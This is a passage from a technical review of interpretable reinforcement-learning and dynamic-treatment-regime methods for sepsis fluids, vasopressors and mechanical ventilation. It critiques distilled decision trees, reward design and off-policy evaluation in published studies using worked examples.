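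Bastani and colleagues define the loss in a state as V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), the teacher's value minus its Q-value for the tree's action. They prove that the average of this loss over the states the tree itself reaches, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the total reward lost by using the tree in place of the teacher. The equality does not hold for states reached under someone else's decisions. The 0.58 in the table above is an average over states that clinicians' treatment produced, so it does not measure the value lost by treating patients according to the tree.

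With only fixed records, researchers cannot run the tree to see how patients would respond. Suppose a clinician gave norepinephrine at 0.10 µg/kg/min in window 3, the tree recommends 0.05, and the record for window 4 shows a pressure of 68 mm Hg. That pressure followed the 0.10 dose, and the pressure after 0.05 is unknown, so the teacher has no new state to label. Over a whole stay, patients treated by the tree could reach states far from any in the records, where the fidelity measured on those records would not apply.

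*Sepsis World Model* (Kiani, Wang and Xu, 2019) presents a simulator, built from MIMIC records, that can stand in for patients when testing reinforcement-learning algorithms. Other researchers have used models of the disease itself. The short, readable dosing formulas in *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment* (2021) halved mortality in a simulated population. Running a tree in such a simulator would correct its copying errors, but only for simulated patients, and a simulator built from records is least reliable for doses that clinicians rarely gave.

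### Actions, values and reasons

A distilled tree can match its teacher's actions, its Q-values or its reasons, and a good score on one does not guarantee the others.

Fidelity as defined above concerns only actions. To copy Q-values, researchers fit a regression tree that predicts the teacher's Q-value for every possible dose. The predicted values show how close the second-best dose was to the best, and they can also lead to a better recommendation. Suppose a leaf holds 100 windows, and the teacher recommends a high dose of norepinephrine in 55 of them and none in the other 45.

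| Dose | Q-value in the 55 windows | Q-value in the 45 windows | Average over the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 12 | 27.4 |
| Moderate | 36 | 35 | 35.6 |
| None | 10 | 40 | 23.5 |

In this leaf, a tree that copies actions recommends the high dose because the teacher chose it most often. A tree that copies Q-values recommends the moderate dose, which has a much better average Q-value, but the tree's fidelity here would be zero since the teacher never chose that dose.

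Matching a network's reasons is harder than matching its recommendations. Many measurements in intensive care rise and fall together, so a tree can reproduce the recommendations using different variables. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes a neural network trained on a simulated model of sepsis. Its overall performance was optimal, but when the researchers removed one input at a time and recomputed survival, they found that it relied almost entirely on previous doses, especially the fluid given in the last four hours, and hardly on the patient's changing condition. If a tree copied this network but happened to split on lactate, clinicians would find it reassuring and learn nothing about the flaw. Changing only the recorded fluid dose and checking whether the network and the tree respond alike would expose the difference.

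How much this matters depends on which model the hospital uses. If the tree replaces the teacher, the tree's questions are the real reasons for each recommendation. If the hospital keeps using the teacher, the tree is only a summary of it and may be wrong. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) gives an example of the second case. A random forest selected people for a hypothetical change in body-mass index, and a small readable model reproduced the forest's predictions well (R² = 0.892, where 1 is a perfect match). But one of the small model's rules covered 80 people, and the forest selected only some of them.

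### Distilled sepsis policies

Few studies have copied intensive-care policies into trees. *From Black Box to Bedside*, by Lan, Yu and Charles, seems to be the only one for a sepsis policy learned from patient records, and there seem to be none for ventilator policies. Lan et al. trained deep Q-networks on MIMIC-III with a penalty that kept the policy close to clinicians' choices. With the penalty, agreement with clinicians rose from 23.1% to 90.6% without lowering the policy's estimated value. They then fitted trees in several ways, including to the teacher network's actions and to its Q-values, and report a fidelity of at least 99.8%.

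At this fidelity, the tree and the network disagree on at most 20 of 10,000 windows. If all 20 were among 600 windows of profound shock, fidelity there would still be 96.7%, but in a group of 50 windows it could be as low as 60%. The abstract calls the trees "shallow" but gives neither their depth nor their fidelity by leaf. A short tree that copies a network almost perfectly suggests that the network's choices were simple. For example, the network may have recommended a few common doses in most windows.

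Researchers more often use a surrogate (a second model fitted to the policy's choices) to rank variables, as the AI Clinician team did with random forests. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) also did this in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They used a language model to score the quality of sepsis patients' courses from 1 to 5, based on discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. They derived a reward from these scores and trained a policy on it. They then fitted forests to predict the policy's dose levels and the clinicians', and ranked the variables by how much worse the predictions became when they shuffled each variable's values in turn.

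Urine output, the SOFA score and the time since the onset of sepsis ranked high for both the learned policy and the clinicians. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy responds to meaningful physiological signals rather than spurious correlations. The ranking is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it does not show whether the policy gives more or less fluid when urine output is low, or at what threshold. Time since onset is also not a physiological signal. The study reports no accuracy for the forests, and if they predicted the policy's doses poorly, the ranking reflects the forests more than the policy. Shuffling also understates the importance of variables that overlap, such as urine output over the last four hours and total urine output, which are both in the state.

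A clinician also cannot read the forest as a decision rule, because its prediction is a vote among all the trees.

### Distil a policy or learn a readable one

The main argument for distillation is that it separates finding a good policy from making it readable. Researchers can use the strongest learning method available and any teacher that returns an action. Training a tree directly is often harder. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, Bastani and colleagues trained a tree directly with an older method, and it scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. When they used VIPER to copy a neural network into a tree, the tree scored 200 with a single question. The direct method had therefore failed to find a perfect policy that a tree could represent.

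A tree can outperform the policy it copies. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree distilled from a neural network earned an average reward of 5,584 over 100 test episodes, compared with 4,530 for the network, mostly because it kept the simulated grid running longer. Trees are also easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues used automated checking to find that a 31-node tree, which had played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests, could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the new version never loses.

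The case against copying a trained policy into a tree goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the model would be unnecessary, and if it doesn't, it is wrong in places the reader cannot identify. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) applies this preference to treatment policies. The argument is strongest when the network still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them. If the tree replaces the network, the reader sees the actual rule, but the tree may still be a poor policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that a copied tree performs badly when no tree can approximate the original policy well, and *Optimal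 Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible performance for their size.

For sepsis, the advantage of a strong teacher is also much less certain. Researchers could run the Pong and power-grid controllers alongside the trees distilled from them and compare their scores, but in sepsis the teacher's value is an estimate from records. A tree with 99.8% fidelity will also copy the teacher's mistakes, such as crediting a low dose with the recovery of patients who were already improving. Distilling is still worthwhile because readers may notice such a mistake in a tree when they would have missed it in a network, but high fidelity does not show that the advice is right.

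Some researchers build a tree without first training another policy to copy. *POETREE* (2022) fits trees to clinicians' decisions about antibiotic prescriptions, and *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) grows a tree directly from recorded outcomes using a method called Conservative Q-Improvement.

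## Growing a tree directly from recorded outcomes: the ventilator study

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025) learned decision trees for ventilator settings from 10,739 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III. Their paper, *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, first appeared in 2024 as *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation*.

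Earlier ventilator policies were hard to read. VentAI, from Peine, Hallawa and colleagues' *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021), sorted patients into clusters much as the AI Clinician did. DeepVent, from *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used a neural network.

### How the tree grows

Lee and colleagues used an algorithm called Conservative Q-Improvement. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in a paper of the same name and tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

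The tree starts as a single leaf that contains every patient. The algorithm treats each leaf as one abstract state, so all patients in a leaf count as being in the same condition. The leaf stores a Q-value for every action and recommends the action with the highest one. After each recorded step, the algorithm updates the Q-value of the action the patient received:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next leaf)

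The learning rate α sets how far one new case moves the estimate. Suppose the old Q-value is 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, the reward is 1.0 and the discount factor is 0.99. The patient moves to a leaf whose best action has a Q-value of 0.40. The new value is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.99 × 0.40), or about 0.59.

Each leaf also keeps a list of candidate questions, with separate Q-values for the patients on either side of each question. The algorithm scores a question by how much the best action on each side improves on the leaf's current value, weighted by the share of patients on that side. In an invented example, the leaf's best action has a Q-value of 0.59. A question puts 30% of the windows on one side, where another action is best, with a Q-value of 0.99, and 70% on the other, where the best action has a Q-value of 0.64. The value of this split is 0.3 × (0.99 − 0.59) + 0.7 × (0.64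 − 0.59) = 0.155. For a leaf further down the tree, the algorithm also multiplies this value by how often patients reach that leaf.

The algorithm adds the question only if the split value exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks slightly with every step and returns to its starting level after each split. With a threshold of 0.20 and the decay rate that Roth and colleagues used, 0.9999 per step, the question above would enter the tree after about 2,550 more steps. The waiting period gives the Q-values time to settle before the tree grows again.

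Conservative Q-Improvement picks the question that most improves the expected reward, whereas CART picks the one that best separates the labels. This keeps the trees small. In the robot test, Roth and colleagues compared it with an older method that adds a question whenever a leaf's Q-values seem to mix two groups. The older method's trees had 194 nodes on average and earned a reward of −75.7 per episode. Conservative Q-Improvement's trees had 20 nodes and earned −18.6, and a version tuned for size had seven nodes and earned −27.2.

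The robot could also explore, acting at random at first and later choosing a random action 5% of the time. Patient records cover only the actions clinicians took, so some of a leaf's Q-values will rest on very few cases. The update takes the best Q-value in the next leaf, which may be a poorly supported estimate that is too high by chance. Conservative Q-Learning, a deep-learning method that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, corrects for this by lowering the Q-values of actions that are rare in the data. Conservative Q-Improvement makes no such correction. The "conservative" in its name refers to how sparingly it adds questions to the tree.

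The formula for the split value may also overrate useless questions in patient records. Roth and colleagues define the gain on each side as the best Q-value there minus the leaf's Q-value for the action just taken. For the robot, that action was usually the leaf's best one, but in patient records it is whatever the clinician chose. If the clinician's choice has a Q-value of 0.30 and the best action 0.59, a question that separates nothing, with a best Q-value of 0.59 on both sides, still appears to gain 0.29. Lee and colleagues describe only one change to the algorithm, a limit on the tree's depth, so some useless questions may have entered their trees this way. The limit does keep the trees small enough to read, with at most eight leaves at depth three and 32 at depth five.

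### Settings and rewards

Lee and colleagues included adults who were ventilated for more than 24 hours and whose survival status at 90 days was known. They required a recorded tidal volume, which restricted the study to volume-controlled ventilation, the mode in which clinicians set the size of each breath. They divided each ventilation period into 4-hour windows and kept at most the first 72 hours. They filled missing measurements with an earlier or later value from up to five windows away, so a patient's state could include a reading taken up to 20 hours afterwards.

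The state has 15 measurements, including oxygen saturation, arterial carbon dioxide pressure and blood pressure. It also has a severity score, which the team computed once per patient by predicting death within 90 days from ten other variables. The actions combine seven levels of tidal volume per kilogram of ideal body weight, four of PEEP and seven of inspired oxygen. That makes 196 combinations, of which clinicians had used 164.

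The reward is based on oxygen saturation rather than survival. It equals the change in saturation from one window to the next, in percentage points, but only if both readings are below 95%. Lee and colleagues set this limit to avoid rewarding excess oxygen, which can harm patients. They also subtract a fixed penalty for a tidal volume of 10 mL/kg or more and another for an oxygen setting of 60% or more. Because the settings are grouped into ranges, they count choices as aggressive from lower values, about 9.1 mL/kg and 55% oxygen.

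| Saturation before | Saturation after | Settings | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | Moderate | +4 |
| 90% | 94% | 70% oxygen | +4 minus the oxygen penalty |
| 90% | 97% | Moderate | 0 |
| 97% | 88% | Moderate | 0 |

The last two rows show odd results of this rule. Raising a patient from 90% to 94% earns four points, but raising them to 97% earns none. A fall from 97% to 88% carries no penalty, and the policy can then earn six points by restoring the patient to 94%. Only 13% of patients started at 95% or below, so for most patients the algorithm can learn mainly from the penalties. The reward also ignores carbon dioxide, although removing it is one of a ventilator's two main jobs.

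### What the simulated patients did

Lee and colleagues compared policies by simulating each patient's course under each one. Given a patient's current state and a proposed ventilator setting, their method searches the records for windows with similar measurements, settings and severity scores. It predicts the patient's next window by averaging what followed these matches, giving more weight to closer ones. For example, if three matches have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and were followed by saturations of 94%, 92% and 97%, the predicted saturation is 93.7%. The policy then chooses a setting for the predicted state, and the process repeats.

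This average is a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Lee and colleagues add a small constant to its denominator. When no past patient resembles the case, the total weight is close to zero, so the constant dominates and the prediction shrinks towards zero. If the team standardised the measurements first, zero represents the average patient, so a simulated patient on a setting that no similar patient received would drift towards average health.

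The team trained deep networks and trees as policies, with and without the penalties. The baseline was a random forest trained to imitate the clinicians, a technique known as behaviour cloning.

| Policy | Ended at 95% saturation or above | Change in saturation among the rest (points) | High tidal volume | High oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 98.10% | −0.47 | 24.19% | 25.57% |
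| Deep network, no penalties | 98.99% | +0.04 | 15.63% | 37.68% |
| Deep network, penalties | 99.87% | +0.63 | 0.76% | 11.75% |
| Tree of depth 3, no penalties | 99.75% | −0.32 | 1.22% | 60.86% |
| Tree of depth 3, penalties | 99.03% | −1.19 | 0% | 0% |
| Tree of depth 5, no penalties | 100% | None below 95% | 0.86% | 99.25% |
| Tree of depth 5, penalties | 99.70% | −1.87 | 0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, the tree achieves "performance comparable to state-of-the-art deep RL methods". The first column of results supports this, but the policies' scores there are nearly the same. The best score came from a tree that gave high oxygen in more than 99% of windows, which no clinician would accept as a general rule. The simulation may also make recovery look too easy, since at least 98% of simulated patients ended at 95% or above under every policy.

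The penalised trees never chose an aggressive setting. But among patients whose oxygen saturation ended below 95%, it fell by 1.19 points with the depth-three tree and 1.87 with the depth-five tree, while it rose by 0.63 with the penalised deep network. Both trees did worse in this group than the policy that imitated clinicians. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, under the heading "The Cost of Interpretability", and attribute it to patients who need aggressive settings. They still conclude that both the trees and the deep networks increased oxygen saturation more than the imitation policy.

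The differences in saturation are unreliable because they come from few patients and each average covers a different group. They cover 0.97% of simulated patients for the penalised tree of depth three, 0.30% for depth five and 0.13% for the penalised network. Even if the team had simulated all 10,739 ventilation periods, these would be about 104, 32 and 14 patients. A policy that leaves one very sick patient below 95%, after a drop of five points, scores −5. If it also left nine other patients below 95% who had improved by one point each, it would score +0.4. The trees may therefore be less inferior than the column suggests, but the data give no good support for calling them comparable.

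### Three estimates, three rankings

Lee and colleagues also scored the policies with two standard methods, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value by learning its Q-values from the records. The deep networks consistently scored higher than the trees under this method. The unpenalised deep network scored particularly poorly under weighted importance sampling. In the team's own simulation, the penalised version of each policy scored better than the unpenalised one.

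Each ranking can be explained without reference to how patients would fare. Fitted Q-evaluation and the deep policies both rely on learned Q-values, which can be too high in the same places, so the method may score the deep policies' mistakes too highly. Weighted importance sampling has few matching patients to use because there are 196 combinations of settings. *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* illustrates that the method becomes less reliable when a learned policy differs greatly from clinical practice. In the simulation, a policy trained to avoid penalties should score well on a measure that includes them. Lee and colleagues present the higher scores of cautious policies as a match with clinical intuition, but those scores partly follow from the reward they chose.

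Whether the readable policy looks better or worse than the network depends on the estimator. Nobody has tried any of these policies on patients, so the records cannot show which ranking is right.

### Reading the published tree

The paper shows half of a penalised tree of depth four. The tree first splits patients by whether their oxygen saturation is below 97.6%, and the half shown is the branch for those below it. The results table covers only depths three and five, so it has no scores for this tree.

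This branch splits mainly on carbon dioxide pressure, at 19.5 and 92.1 mm Hg. The normal range is about 35 to 45, so almost all patients fall in the middle group, where carbon dioxide plays little further part. A patient at 38 mm Hg can get the same settings as one at 88, whom a clinician would regard as dangerously under-ventilated. Lee and colleagues themselves say that clinicians aim for very different ranges.

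The algorithm may have chosen these thresholds because of chance results in small groups, a risk that also affects the rare actions in the AI Clinician's table. Weighting by group size reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Other parts of the tree are closer to bedside practice. It uses the ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to inspired oxygen, a standard measure of how badly the lungs are failing. Among patients with carbon dioxide above 92.1 mm Hg, it recommends a PEEP of 10 cm H₂O if systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat) is at least 96 mm Hg. Below that, it recommends a PEEP of 5 and a tidal volume of 7.1 mL/kg. This makes sense because a high PEEP can hinder the return of blood to the heart. But when carbon dioxide is this high, clinicians would usually also raise the number of breaths per minute, which is not among the tree's actions.

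When mean airway pressure is very high and carbon dioxide is moderately raised, the tree increases both tidal volume and PEEP. Lee and colleagues suggest that PEEP may reopen collapsed parts of the lung while larger breaths clear carbon dioxide. But both settings also raise mean airway pressure, so the recommendation could keep a patient on the same branch. When mean airway pressure is low, the tree cuts tidal volume sharply. The smallest volume in the tree is 3.4 mL/kg, or about 240 mL for a patient with an ideal weight of 70 kg. Around 150 mL of that would normally stay in the airways and take no part in gas exchange.

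The most important problem a reader can find in the tree is that its leaves recommend only 40% to 50% oxygen, even for a patient with a saturation of 80%. This limit is consistent with the falls in saturation among the patients who ended below 95%, since the penalised trees in the results table also never reached 55% oxygen. With a neural network, someone would find the same gap only by testing it with a very sick patient's data.

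The 2024 version of the paper raises another clinical objection to a tree of depth three that first checks whether saturation is above 95%. Clinicians may not adjust the ventilator when saturation is above that level and changing little, so half of the tree could be useless to them. They also accept lower saturations in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure and a common reason for ventilation.

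### Building guidelines into the policy

Penalties discourage a setting but do not forbid it. In *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024) used ventilation guidelines as hard limits instead. They translated the guidelines by hand into constraints and used a filter to remove every forbidden setting from the policy's options. Such limits are useful because a policy learned from patient records can pick up settings that the guidelines forbid. Clinicians worldwide often do not follow guidelines for protecting the lungs, according to *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, a protocol for a multicentre observational study.

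The team applied the filter either after learning or during it. In an invented example, setting A leads to a condition where the best next setting is worth 80 but forbidden, and the best permitted one is worth 50. Setting B leads to a condition where the best permitted setting is worth 60. If the filter acts only after learning, the algorithm values A at 80 and chooses it, but the best next setting it can then use is worth only 50. If the filter acts during learning, the algorithm values A at 50 and B at 60, so it chooses B.

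Using MIMIC-III, den Hengst and colleagues found that both kinds of filter made safe actions more likely than in the unfiltered policy but slightly lowered the estimated reward. Safe actions are those that follow the guideline, so enforcing it improves this figure almost by definition. The estimated reward, which reflects survival at 90 days, was higher than the clinicians' under fitted Q-evaluation. But the effective sample size for the learned policies was low, especially for the one that always picked a single best action, so the estimates from reweighted patients depend on few people.

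The team also tried adding rewards for patient conditions that are desirable under the guidelines, but these had no positive effect. Den Hengst's thesis, *Learning to Behave* (2023), describes such rewards as tedious to design and specific to each problem. He also asks how to write constraints that are expressive enough for real rules and clear enough for experts to check. With a filter, a clinician can read the limits but not the policy's reasons for choosing one permitted setting over another.

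A filter that banned oxygen above 50% would also repeat the tree's mistake, denying the sickest patients a treatment they need however well the policy followed the rule. Limits therefore need exceptions for severe cases, and clinicians can check a written rule for these before anyone uses it. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* also supports restricting ventilator policies to prevent potentially unsafe recommendations.

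Lee and colleagues' trees seem to be the only ventilator policy learned from patient records that clinicians can read as a set of rules. Recent work has mostly pursued other goals. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) combines continuous and discrete settings, and *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a policy on digital twins, computer models that stand in for patients. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* produces readable rules, such as a condition on age and breathing rate, but they predict when a child can come off the ventilator and do not choose its settings.

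*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that clinicians can review, with safety checks and traceable evidence for each recommendation. In replays of past intensive-care stays and in expert reviews, the recommendations became more acceptable and took fewer rounds of interaction. Neither result shows whether patients would do better on the recommended settings.

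## If-then rules for fluids in sepsis from backward induction

Statisticians studied sequences of treatment decisions before researchers applied reinforcement learning to sepsis. They call a policy for such a sequence a dynamic treatment regime. It has one rule for each decision point, or stage, and usually only a few stages. Each rule can use everything recorded so far, including earlier treatments, so the method does not need the Markov assumption. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) traces the search for the best regime to work by Murphy in 2003 and Robins in 2004.

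### Working backwards from the last stage

The best treatment today depends on what clinicians will do later. Backward induction therefore starts with the last decision, which has no later choices after it. With two stages, the calculation is:

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = average outcome of patients with history h₂ who received treatment a₂

V₂(h₂) = the highest Q₂(h₂, a₂) among the available treatments

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = average of V₂ among patients with history h₁ who received treatment a₁

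At each stage, the rule picks the treatment with the highest Q-value. In the following invented example, patients in septic shock receive either liberal or restricted fluid on day 1 and again on day 3.

| Fluid on day 1 | Urine output on day 3 | Share of that day-1 group | Survival with liberal fluid on day 3 | Survival with restricted fluid on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Good | 70% | 80% | 90% |
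| Liberal | Poor | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Restricted | Good | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| Restricted | Poor | 50% | 65% | 50% |

On day 3, patients who had liberal fluid on day 1 do better with restricted fluid, and the others do better with liberal fluid. Two patients with the same urine output can therefore get opposite advice if they were treated differently on day 1. If everyone gets the better option on day 3, survival is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% after liberal fluid on day 1 and 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 65 = 75% after restricted fluid, so the day-1 rule is to give liberal fluid.

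Comparing the recorded outcomes directly would have wrongly favored restricted fluid on day 1. If clinicians gave liberal fluid on day 3 to 80% of every group, survival would be 70.6% after liberal fluid on day 1 and 73% after restricted fluid. Liberal fluid on day 1 looks worse only because most patients got too much on day 3.

Wang and Tom list the conditions under which this calculation is valid on patient records. Patients' recorded outcomes must be the ones they would have had if a regime had assigned the same treatments, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Clinicians must sometimes have given each treatment to patients with each history, and the records must contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Reinforcement learning from records needs similar conditions, but statisticians state them as part of the method.

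With many measurements, researchers need a regression model to estimate the Q-values, and a poor model can shift a rule's thresholds. Wang and Tom simulated an HIV study in which the best rule was to treat patients whose count of CD4 immune cells was below 250 at the first stage and 360 at the second. A linear model of the Q-values, fitted to 1,000 patients, gave thresholds of about 199 and 319. A-learning, which models only the difference between treatments and the chance of receiving each, gave about 249 and 359. Both rules are equally easy to read, so a clinician could not tell from the rule alone that the linear model's thresholds were wrong.

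### Turning the estimates into a short list

*Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2016) estimates the Q-values with a flexible model and then simplifies only the rule. The algorithm builds a decision list for each stage, one clause at a time. A clause can use at most two variables, each with a threshold, such as "if pressure is 60 or less and urine output is above 500 mL, give liberal fluid".

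To choose the first clause, the algorithm tries many combinations of condition and treatment. For each combination, it calculates the average outcome if patients who meet the condition get that treatment and everyone else gets the treatment that the flexible model predicts is best for them. It picks the clause with the highest average after adding small bonuses for covering more patients and using fewer variables. It then chooses a second clause for the remaining patients, and so on. If the list reaches its maximum length, the last clause gives all remaining patients the same treatment.

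In the example above, the day-3 rule is a list with two clauses. It restricts fluid if the patient had liberal fluid on day 1 and gives liberal fluid otherwise. If half of the patients had liberal fluid on day 1, average survival with this list is 78%. The best list with a single clause restricts fluid for everyone and gives 73%, five percentage points lower.

An earlier version of the algorithm chose each clause as if everyone outside it would get the same treatment. This can fail when a treatment helps patients with low or high values of a measurement but harms those in between. There may be no single threshold that does better than treating everyone, so the older algorithm stops adding clauses. The newer one adds a clause for the low values and leaves the other patients for later clauses.

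When the algorithm moves back a stage, it assumes that patients will later follow the list, so the earlier rule accounts for any benefit lost by simplifying the later one. Later clauses are harder to estimate because each one depends on the clauses before it. In Zhang, Laber and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for continuous measurements, errors shrink as a power of the number of patients, and each clause multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so errors shrink more slowly. They illustrated the method with a trial in bipolar disorder, and they see such lists mainly as a source of hypotheses for further research.

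### Splitting on the effect of treatment

A decision tree that predicts survival may split patients by how sick they are, which does not show whom a treatment helps. Causal trees, which Athey and Imbens proposed in 2016, are designed to split patients into groups in which the treatment has different effects. In the following invented example, the four groups are the same size and half of each received liberal fluid.

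| Lactate (mmol/L) | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Survival, liberal fluid | Survival, restricted fluid | Effect of liberal fluid (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | Below 60 | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| 4 or less | 60 or more | 80% | 90% | −10 |
| Above 4 | Below 60 | 55% | 45% | +10 |
| Above 4 | 60 or more | 45% | 55% | −10 |

An ordinary tree would split on lactate, because survival is 85% at low lactate and 50% at high lactate. But liberal fluid has an average effect of zero on both sides of that split. A causal tree would split on pressure, because liberal fluid helps below 60 and harms above it, even though average survival is 67.5% on both sides.

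Blümlein and colleagues extended causal trees to several stages in 2022. As Wang and Tom describe the method, the algorithm starts with the last stage and compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients in each leaf. If a patient received the worse treatment at that stage, the algorithm adds the estimated loss back to that patient's outcome before growing the tree for the previous stage. The comparison is fair only if the treated and untreated patients in a leaf are alike, so researchers may need to reweight them.

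Wang and Tom tested causal trees on simulated patients with three decision stages. In the first two, the correct rule was to treat if either of two measurements was above a threshold. With 1,000 patients, the trees made the right decision at all three stages for 75% of patients, compared with 71% for A-learning and 66% for the linear Q-value model. At the third stage, where the correct rule depended on the sum of two measurements, A-learning was right for 94% of patients and the tree for 87%. The trees were also more sensitive to sample size, and with 500 patients their advantage over A-learning fell to about two percentage points.

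### Fluid rules for days 1, 3 and 5

Zhang, Zheng and Liu (2020), in *Individualized fluid administration for critically ill patients with sepsis*, applied backward induction to the records of 22,868 patients from the eICU database, which covers 335 intensive-care units. They used an older definition of sepsis, based on infection and signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast heart rate. On days 1, 3 and 5, the choice was between liberal fluid (at least 40 mL/kg over 24 hours, or 2.8 litres for a 70 kg adult) and restricted fluid. The team chose this threshold to divide the patients evenly, not for a medical reason. The outcome was survival time up to hospital discharge.

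The rules are weighted sums. If a patient's score is above zero, the rule recommends liberal fluid.

| Term in the score | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.248 | +0.116 | −0.557 |
| On a ventilator | +0.357 | +0.534 | +0.656 |
| Mean arterial pressure (p, mm Hg) | +0.707 × (p/20) − 0.114 × (p/20)² | −0.163 × (p/20) | −0.0019 × p |
| Heart rate | +0.085 per 20 beats/min | – | +0.0017 per beat/min |
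| Age | −0.067 per 10 years | – | – |
| Type of unit | −0.198 (medical) to +1.485 (neurological) | – | – |
| Temperature | – | −0.0037 per °C | – |
| Urine output | – | +0.019 per litre on day 1, +0.175 per litre on day 2 | – |
| Earlier liberal fluid | – | +0.242 for day 1, +0.151 for day 2 | +0.115 for day 3, +0.432 for day 4, −0.457 if both |

The team dropped lactate because its effect was not statistically significant. Temperature's effect was significant, but a fever of 40 °C lowers the score by only about 0.01 compared with a normal temperature, so temperature almost never changes the advice.

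In the day-1 rule, the blood pressure term is highest at 62.1 mm Hg and falls on either side, although Zhang, Zheng and Liu interpret the rule as favouring more fluid below 62.1 and less above. For a 66-year-old on a ventilator in a mixed medical and surgical unit, with a heart rate of 109, the score is +0.07 at a pressure of 80 mm Hg, +0.15 at 57 and −0.05 at 35. A positive score means liberal fluid, so the rule gives this patient liberal fluid at a nearly normal pressure and restricts it in profound shock.

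The day-5 rule is roughly to give liberal fluid to patients on a ventilator and restrict it for everyone else. Patients on a ventilator score above zero at any ordinary heart rate and blood pressure, whatever fluid they received earlier. Without a ventilator, a patient with a pressure of 65 would score above zero only with a heart rate of about 147 or more, and only after liberal fluid on day 4 but not on day 3. Clinicians would question this rule, because extra fluid can leak into injured lungs. On day 1, the type of unit outweighs the patient's condition. Moving the same patient from a medical to a neurological unit adds 1.68 to the score, more than any plausible change in blood pressure.

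In the team's comparison with actual treatment, 19.3% of patients received liberal fluid on day 1 when the rule favoured restricted fluid, and this rose to 29.5% on day 5. But on day 1 more patients, 23%, received restricted fluid when the rule favoured liberal fluid. The team also counted only 30% of patients as having received liberal fluid on day 1, although the median intake was 38.9 mL/kg, just below the threshold. Patients with no recorded intake may have been counted as restricted, which would matter in a database with patchy infusion records.

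The study estimated that the rules would increase median survival time from 4.1 to 5.7 days. This does not mean that patients would live 1.6 days longer, because about 83% of them left hospital alive and the study stopped counting their survival time at that point. If a patient received the recommended treatment, the method keeps the recorded time. Otherwise, it multiplies the time by a factor above one, so two days become 2.7 if the score is 0.3 or −0.3. The predicted time can never be shorter than the recorded one, so the estimate was certain to favour the rules, and the reported p-value below 0.001 adds little evidence. Zhang, Zheng and Liu asked for validation in new patients.

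### Five classes of septic shock

Ma, Liu and colleagues, including Zhongheng Zhang, sorted patients into classes before estimating doses in *Individualized resuscitation strategy for septic shock* (2021). Zhang was also first author of the 2020 study, which had presented its rules as interpretable, but the 2021 paper described such models as having "limited explainability".

The team studied 1,437 patients with septic shock in 25 Chinese teaching hospitals in 2016 and 2017, of whom 29% died. They fitted a statistical model to 17 measurements, including age, lactate and creatinine (a marker of kidney function), and found five classes of patients. K-means clustering also supported five classes. Patients could change class from day to day. The team then estimated the best doses of fluid and norepinephrine on days 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, using the patient's class as one input.

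| Class | Patients on day 0 | Died in hospital | Main feature | Estimated best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 380 | 32% | Readings near the average | More fluid than given on day 0, less from day 3; more norepinephrine early |
| 2. Critical | 115 | 41% | Median lactate 11.1 mmol/L | Larger fluid volumes than other classes all week; less norepinephrine than given on day 0 |
| 3. Kidney dysfunction | 723 | 27% | High creatinine, acidic blood | More fluid than given on day 0, less from day 1; more norepinephrine early |
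| 4. Respiratory failure | 81 | 42% | Median carbon dioxide pressure 60 mm Hg | More fluid and norepinephrine than given on day 0 |
| 5. Mild | 138 | 21% | Median age 42 | More norepinephrine than given on day 0 |

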